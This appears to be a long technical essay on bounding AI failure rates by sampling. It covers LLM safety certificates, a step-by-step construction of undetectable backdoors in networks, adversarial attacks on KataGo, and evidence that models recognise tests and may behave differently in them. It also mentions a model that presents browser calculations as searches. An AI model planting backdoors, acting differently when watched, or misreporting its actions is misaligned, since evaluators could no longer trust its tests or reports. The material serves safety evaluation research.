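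Many published evaluations use a simpler formula based on the bell curve, which puts the error bar at $\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ around the observed rate $\hat p$. With no failures, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the error bar, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller benchmarks. They prefer two other intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. That is a fair objection when comparing models, but the extra width is useful for a safety bound because it guarantees that the stated confidence is never too high.

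Some evaluations produce a score between 0 and 1 for each run instead of a pass or fail. Hoeffding's inequality covers these. With 95% confidence, the true average is at most the sample average plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\approx\frac{1.22}{\sqrt n}.$$

This margin shrinks much more slowly than $3/n$. After 3,000 runs it is 2.2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million runs. Chernoff bounds, a related family, account for the size of the average, so they give smaller margins when failures are rare.

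Measuring a rate precisely can take far more runs than showing that it is low. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider how to decide whether a network's failure rate is above or below 10%, to within 0.1 percentage points and with 99% confidence. Applying Chernoff bounds directly takes over 55 million runs, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics chip for one large image classifier. Their tool, PROVERO, saves runs by first testing whether the rate is clearly above or below the threshold, so it needs high precision only in close cases.

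### Certificates for language models

Several research groups now apply these bounds to language models. They write a program that generates random prompts, which fixes the distribution exactly, and call the resulting interval a certificate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's answers change with the demographic group in the prompt, so each draw is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

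Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related but milder questions and linked the similar ones in a graph. Each random conversation follows a path through the graph. In one variant, the path moves towards the harmful goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal, so a distribution can include an adaptive attacker, provided the attacker follows a fixed rule. They drew 50 conversations for each goal and distribution, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer revealed the harmful information.

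The median 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's rate of catastrophic failure was 72% to 94% on cybercrime questions in random order, some with a jailbreak (text meant to defeat safety training) added. For Amazon's Nova Premier it was 0 to 7.1%, which is the interval for 50 conversations without a failure. DeepSeek-R1 therefore fails often on these questions. Nova Premier's result is still compatible with a catastrophic failure in one conversation in 14, and no model could have got a lower upper bound from only 50 conversations. Six models, 68 goals and four distributions give 1,632 intervals, of which about 80 could miss the true value at 95% confidence, though this affects the medians much less.

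A small sample can still reveal a large failure. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for writing such prompt distributions and use it to test models that answer questions about images of simulated roads. One question is whether a right turn is possible, and the correct answer is always yes. With 200 images for each weather condition, the interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The abstract calls the answers in rain unsafe, but the model's mistake was to refuse a turn that the specification counts as possible, citing poor visibility. The interval is sound, but whether the behaviour is dangerous depends on the specification.

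*BEAVER* (2025) describes a tool that, instead of sampling an answer to each prompt, calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's answer breaks a rule. Only the choice of prompts is then random. Using 300 prompts per task, the paper reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models.

### Where the premises break

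These bounds hold only if the sampled inputs come from the distribution that matters. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a mismatch. Its system lets a small model answer alone when the model's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. The thresholds were chosen on ARC, a set of science questions, to keep errors below 20%. On another set, TruthfulQA, the error rates of five models exceeded that limit by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. The mismatch is more serious when an adversary picks the inputs or the model detects that it is being tested.

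Draws must also be independent, but benchmark questions often come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger hypothetical population, and allows for related questions being drawn together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, and Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the DROP questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio of the two standard errors was 1.88.

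Miller's correction estimates the grouping effect from how scores vary within groups. In a sample without failures, scores don't vary, so the corrected error bar is also zero. A cautious engineer would then count groups instead of questions. If 3,000 clean runs consist of 100 requests in 30 paraphrases each, and the model treats all paraphrases of a request alike, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.1%. In the extreme case, repeated answers to a single prompt bound the failure rate only for that prompt. Usual practice is much less cautious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

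Choosing a model by its test results also invalidates the simple bound. If a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, each version has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who releases that version and quotes the $3/n$ bound is relying mostly on luck, because all 20 versions fail equally often. The bound is also invalid when a developer fixes the failures and reruns the same test, or when benchmark questions leak into the training data.

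There are two ways to repair this. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) keeps a separate set of examples for certification and divides the permitted 5% error among all the candidates. The clean-sample bound then grows slowly with the number of candidates, from $3/n$ for one to $6/n$ for 20 and $9/n$ for 400. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) instead proves a bound that holds for every candidate at once, so the developer may choose after seeing the data, but the calculation must account for a full description of the chosen candidate.

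Somebody or something also has to recognise a failure. If a grader misses a fraction $m$ of them, a clean sample only supports a bound of

$$\frac{3}{n(1-m)},$$

so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound. If it never notices one particular kind, the test gives no bound for that kind at all. False alarms cause the opposite problem. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will flag about 30 in a clean sample of 3,000, and counting them as failures would raise the bound to about 1.4%. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but missed failures are harder to correct because somebody has to measure how often the grader misses them. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues that makes such a correction for AI judges.

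Finally, the tested model must be the one people use, with the same settings. Temperature, for example, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from one model to one prompt and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. An update to the weights, a new system prompt or access to a new tool can also make an old bound irrelevant. If a model remembers earlier conversations, its failure rate may also change as its memory fills up.

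### When one in a billion is too often

Engineers of safety-critical software met these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that may fail with a probability of only $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ on a mission of one to ten hours. It concludes that statistical testing cannot establish such figures because it would take far too long. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that such requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour prompted the earlier paper. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours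 without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli also reject two apparent shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still needs too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail independently once in 100,000 runs, both fail on the same run only once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli consider the assumption of independence problematic, and checking it by experiment would take about as many runs as testing the combined system directly.

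Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

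Many tests of language models are short, unlike tests of flight software. At one second per prompt, three billion runs would take 95 years on one machine but about five weeks on 1,000. Rare-event methods aim to use far fewer runs. However, the premises would have to hold to the same precision. If one real prompt in a million comes from a source that the test distribution leaves out, and the model fails on all of those, the true failure rate is 1,000 times the certified one. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would leave three million answers to check by hand. For very low failure rates, these errors may limit testing more than computing time does.

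### Adding what is known beforehand

A common reply is that engineers usually know something about the system before testing. They may have a proof about part of it, or a good record from earlier versions. A Bayesian calculation expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible value of $p$, and updates it with the test results.

If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the calculation gains almost nothing. After $n$ clean runs, there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, practically the same number as before. The calculation also gives the chance that the next $m$ runs will be clean:

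$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean runs, then, there is only an even chance of getting through another 3,000 without a failure.

A stronger prior can change the result enormously. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, before testing, that a system's failure probability is practically zero, well below one in a billion. The remaining 10% can take different forms:

| If the system is not that good | Confidence in "practically zero" after 3,000 clean runs |
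|---|---|
| Any failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 99.996% |
| The failure probability is one in a million | 90.03% |

In the first case, the tests rule out nearly all the bad possibilities, so 3,000 runs seem to give as much assurance as billions would. In the second, a bad system would almost certainly pass too, so passing is very weak evidence that the system is good, and raising the confidence to 99% would take about 2.4 million clean runs. Both engineers began 90% sure and saw the same results. They disagree only about failure rates far too low for 3,000 runs to detect, so the tests cannot show which of them is right.

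The Bayesian reply is therefore only as strong as the evidence behind the prior. Bowyer and colleagues note that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but they use a uniform one because the information needed for an informative prior is usually unavailable or unreliable, and an arbitrary choice introduces bias.

A proof can sometimes reduce the number of tests without any prior. The cubic proof for the largest-of-four networks verifies about 95.3% of sequences, so all the failures must lie in the other 4.7%. If an engineer samples only from that region, 1,000 tests without a failure would bound the overall failure rate at $0.047\times0.3\%$, or about 0.014%, compared with 0.3% when sampling from the whole input space. For a typical one of these networks, though, 1,000 draws from the region would include around 17 failures, because failures are about 20 times as common there as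 in the whole input space.

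## Which failures does sampling miss?

A sample bounds the failure probability only under the distribution that supplied it. Suppose an engineer draws test inputs from $D$, while real use follows another distribution, $D'$. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[\neg S(x,f(x))\big]\le c\cdot\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\neg S(x,f(x))\big].$$

If $c$ is 10, a bound of 0.1% in testing becomes a bound of 1% in use. The inequality is useless when $c$ is very large, and no finite $c$ exists if real use includes inputs that could never have come up in testing. Rare triggers, adversaries and models that behave differently under test can all cause such a mismatch between testing and use.

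### Triggers and secret keys

Suppose somebody has trained a language model to misbehave whenever a prompt begins with five particular tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of uniformly random tokens begins with those five with probability $1/50{,}000^5$, or about $3\times10^{-24}$. Three billion random prompts would have roughly one chance in 100 trillion of including the trigger. Sampling a million prompts a second would take about 30 billion years to reach a 95% chance of including it.

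The statistical bound from such a test is correct, since the failure probability under random prompts is tiny. But whoever planted the trigger can include it in every prompt, which raises the failure probability to 100%.

An engineer might hope to search for the trigger more cleverly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this can be hopeless too. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unremarkable details, such as the last digits of the amount. It can do this with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

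1. The firm trains an honest network.
2. It adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the network's output. Otherwise the honest output goes through.
4. To get an application approved, the firm signs it with the secret key and writes the signature into the unremarkable details.

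By the theorem, anyone can add such a backdoor to any network, and no efficient test that only queries the network can detect it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof works because finding an input on which the honest and backdoored networks differ would amount to forging a signature. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help, since each signature is valid only for its own message.

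The theorem needs inputs long enough to hold a secure signature. A 256-bit signature has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so the theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden in a network whose inputs can all be listed. If somebody had planted a single bad answer in one of the largest-of-four networks, running the network on all 16.8 million sequences would find it in seconds. The cubic proof would never certify that sequence as correct, but it might not expose it either, because the sequence could be among the 4.7% that the proof leaves unsettled.

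An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off. They also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly, but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. Telling these weights from properly drawn ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A version for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

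A weakness of this construction is that the firm adds the same secret vector to every input, so one leaked example reveals the backdoor. Developers of today's large networks also train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far the hidden version could survive further training.

Where the construction applies, it limits verifiers as well as tests. Every input to the backdoored network has a close neighbour with the opposite label, so a sound verifier can never certify the network as robust to changes of that size. If the verifier quickly certified even a modest share of honest networks, its verdicts could be used to distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So a fast, sound verifier must answer "unknown" almost every time on both. A complete verifier would eventually find the backdoor but could take exponential time.

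The bank could defend against the backdoor without detecting it. It could supply the random numbers for training itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm trained the network as agreed. It could also average the network's outputs over random noise around each input, which neutralises the backdoor if the noise is larger than the firm's changes to the input. But a firm that knows the noise level can make its changes larger.

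### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC, consider an easier task for the defender. Nobody has to find the trigger in advance. The defender receives a network and one input, and has to say whether that input is setting off a backdoor. They describe the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an honest function $f$.
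2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must work out which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could be mirror images of each other, and no defender could do better than guessing.

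With unlimited computing time, the defender can use the suspect network as a teacher. The defender draws fresh inputs, labels them with the network, learns from those labels to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with what the network actually outputs. Since the trigger is rare, it almost never affects the labels, so the prediction reflects the honest function. Several repetitions and a majority vote make the verdict more reliable. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable chance of a wrong verdict is

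$$d\,\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. For the five-token trigger, $\varepsilon$ is about $3\times10^{-24}$, so even with $d=10^{15}$ the product is only about three in a billion. The rarity that defeats sampling works in the defender's favour here.

The defence can take a lot of computing time, because the defender has to learn the function again. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficient to learn. They also prove that none exists for logic circuits of moderate size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. The defender does better with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random,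 the defender can check one in the time it takes to evaluate a single tree. The negative result covers some large neural networks, because they can imitate circuits, but little follows from it about the networks that ordinary training produces.

In concurrent work, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues tried to correct the answer instead of flagging a problem. Christiano and colleagues report that this method needs only queries and is efficient for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial. Language models are very different from such functions.

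### Opponents of a Go program

Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo whose network it could query. The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

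As far as Wang and colleagues know, neither KataGo's training against itself nor three years of public use had exposed the weakness. One of them, a Go expert, then learned to exploit it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developer and others have since tried to fix the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of fix, training new adversaries against each repaired program. Some results from the two papers are below. The programs play better when they search more.

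| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

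All of these wins used some form of the ring. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, with an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones.

A successful search of this kind proves that a failure exists. Anyone can replay the game and see the blunder, and the win rate measures the failure probability against that opponent. An unsuccessful search proves much less. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version searching 32 positions per move. By the $3/n$ rule, the adversary's true win rate was probably below 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. The 6% bound was correct for the original adversary but did not apply to the one trained further.

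In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the final program until the adversary stopped improving. It won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, so judging from that search for failures alone, the program looked nearly safe. But a different adversary won 42% of games against the same program when the program searched 16 times as many positions. Some adversaries from earlier rounds had also done poorly against the programs they trained on, but the final adversary beat all of those programs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker adversaries did poorly because they had got stuck in training, not because their opponents were robust.

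No general formula turns a failed search into a bound on failures, because the search isn't a random sample of what other attackers might try. A failed search is evidence against a weakness only to the extent that it would have found one had it existed. Engineers can check this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the search finds, but the result may not apply to other kinds of weakness. A failed search does give some information about how much computation an attack needs. The repairs raised that amount, though Tseng and colleagues still beat the nine-round program with an adversary that took 26% as much computation to train as the program itself.

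The same caution applies to a more recent repair. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones, which mainly detect local patterns. In 720 games that started from ring positions, the original adversary's attack succeeded 24% of the time against the combined network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. The researchers didn't train a new adversary against the combined network, so this improvement is shown only against the old one.

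Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so enumeration could not have caught this. A proof would need a specification, and nobody can compute perfect play to serve as one. A narrower specification might be enough, such as requiring the network to correctly classify any ring of stones as safe or unsafe. Proving that would have ruled out most of these attacks, but the proof would have to cover rings of every size and shape. Current verifiers can handle only small regions for large networks. A local proof around one known ring would not help much, because each new adversary found a different variant.

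### Inputs that look like tests

Real use can also drift away from the tests without any opponent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models. For many of them, the rate varied more over the life of one model than it did between one model and the next. (Changes to the system prompt may account for some of this.)

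A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Since its weights are fixed, it can treat tests differently only if test inputs look different, and many do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning during the conversations for remarks about being tested for alignment and, more broadly, about how people oversee or grade it.

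| Source of conversations | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model's reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

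How often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested can be a poor guide to how often it can detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal values of each of the six models studied.

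Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism* cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates (a gap of over 1%) when they appeared to be observed. It also cites a study that found that voicing awareness had little effect on behaviour.

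Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal patterns that represent being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users.

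Even a modest effect can undermine a bound. The scheming tests in the table consisted of about 10,000 conversations, and GPT-5.2 labelled all but about one of them as tests. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, 10,000 clean results of this kind would provide about as much information on real use as a single conversation. The absence of any sign of a test would act as a trigger that real users set off and testers don't, so more tests of the same kind would not help.

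Exhaustive enumeration would detect a model that behaves differently in tests than in use, because no input would go untested. A proof that a property holds for every input would also rule out this failure. Both methods would have to cover everything the model receives in use, including system prompts and tool results, which makes them infeasible for language models. A proof about average-case behaviour can miss the failure, as sampling can, if it averages over inputs that are recognisable as tests.

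### Replaying real conversations

The practical alternative is to make the tests resemble real use, which brings $c$ closer to 1. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million real conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The similar rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that the model can't tell the two apart, since a different question or a subtler cue might separate them.

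OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checked its forecasts against the new models' behaviour once they were in service. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among the misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it came closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

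The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The large errors remained when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so they came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live service rather than from the conversations. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

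Older or less representative conversations give worse forecasts. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This matters for outside auditors, who usually have only public data.

Agents, which take actions through software tools, are harder to replay because a new model may run commands that the old one never did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, among other things, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

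Replay can only include what past users did. A model that misbehaved only when it saw news from after its release would pass, because no earlier conversation contains that news. New features and more capable models also change what people ask for. Replay is still sampling, so it misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on adversarial testing for rarer risks.

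## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

If a test distribution is broad enough to cover every input a model might receive in use, many of those inputs will be extremely unlikely in the test. The constant $c$ that converts test failure rates into rates in use is then very large, perhaps a billion. With $c$ at a billion, a test failure probability of $10^{-15}$ would still guarantee a failure rate in use of at most one in a million, but ordinary sampling can't establish a probability that small. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper from ARC, pose the problem of estimating the probability that a model produces a given output when that probability is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the model can feasibly be run.

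A toy model can illustrate how one might estimate the probability of such rare failures. The model receives six random digits and fails only on 777777, so its failure probability is one in a million. Each 7 in the input also slightly raises the model's internal score for the failing output.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution $G$, which makes failures more common, and then corrects for the change. Each failing input $x$ counts as $D(x)/G(x)$ of a failure, so the estimate from $n$ draws is

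$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failing } x}\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}.$$

Suppose $G$ picks 7 half the time for each digit and splits the other half equally among the other nine. The toy model now fails once in 64 draws, and each failure counts as $(0.1/0.5)^6=0.000064$. A typical run of 1,000 draws contains about 16 failures, which gives an estimate of 1.02 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 16 million draws to produce as many failures.

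The estimate is right on average as long as $G$ can produce every failing input, but any single estimate may be badly wrong. If the model also fails on 333333, the true probability is two in a million. That input comes up only once in 34 million draws from $G$, so 1,000 draws will almost always give an estimate near one in a million, with no sign in the sample that it is half the true value.

Choosing $G$ is therefore the hard part. Wu and Hilton try two methods that use gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the score for the target output. ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) makes tokens with high estimates more likely at each position separately. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Its steps are based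 on an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

### Extrapolating from internal values

Activation extrapolation estimates a failure's probability without searching for inputs that cause it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations (the network's internal values) or to the output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The estimate is the area under the curve beyond the point where the gap reaches zero.

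Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the toy model's activations separately represent how well the first three digits and the last three match 777. Among 10,000 random inputs, about 10 have a matching first half and about 10 a matching second half, but probably none has both. Pairing every first half with every second half gives 100 million combinations, of which about $10\times10=100$ fail, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million, the same as the true rate.

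The advantage disappears if one part alone decides the output. If the two parts aren't independent, the estimate is wrong. For example, if real inputs never had two identical halves, the toy model would never fail, but QLD would still estimate a failure rate of one in a million.

### A contest with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared the four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. As a stand-in for a failure, they used the event that the model gives one particular token the highest score. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, all with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and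 allowed each method roughly 65,000 runs.

For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
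| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one input distribution and 2.30 on another, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49. Giving QLD many more samples helped only up to a point, so its main problem is the independence assumption.

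The scoring itself has a weakness. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They score the raw estimates with a different loss:

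$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^q (t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $q=0$. At $\alpha=1.5$, the loss penalizes an underestimate about as much as an overestimate by the same factor, and a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, this is Wu and Hilton's loss.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu also introduce a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which writes a rare event as a product of more common ones. In the toy model, let $F_k$ mean "at least $k$ sevens". Then

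$$\Pr[F_6]=\Pr[F_1]\cdot\Pr[F_2\mid F_1]\cdots\Pr[F_6\mid F_5].$$

The six factors are about 47%, 24%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. Their product is one in a million, but a modest sample can estimate each of them:

1. Run the model on random inputs and score how close each comes to failure.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the inputs pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold.
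4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the threshold is failure itself, then multiply the shares.

Stefan Webb and colleagues applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers in 2019. The technique is harder to apply to text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), alters final-layer activations instead. It fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to about 65,000 activations, then moves a population of 2,000 points towards the target, keeping about 40% at each level. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

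They reran the earlier contest, after fixing a bug in the QLD code. These are the average losses under two settings of the penalty:

| Method | Equal penalties: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha=2$): 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

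The 2024 winners now come last because their estimates of zero are penalized, although the size of the penalty depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. Which of the other two methods is better depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. QLD tends to overestimate, so it does better when underestimates are penalized more. It is also 300 to 400 times faster.

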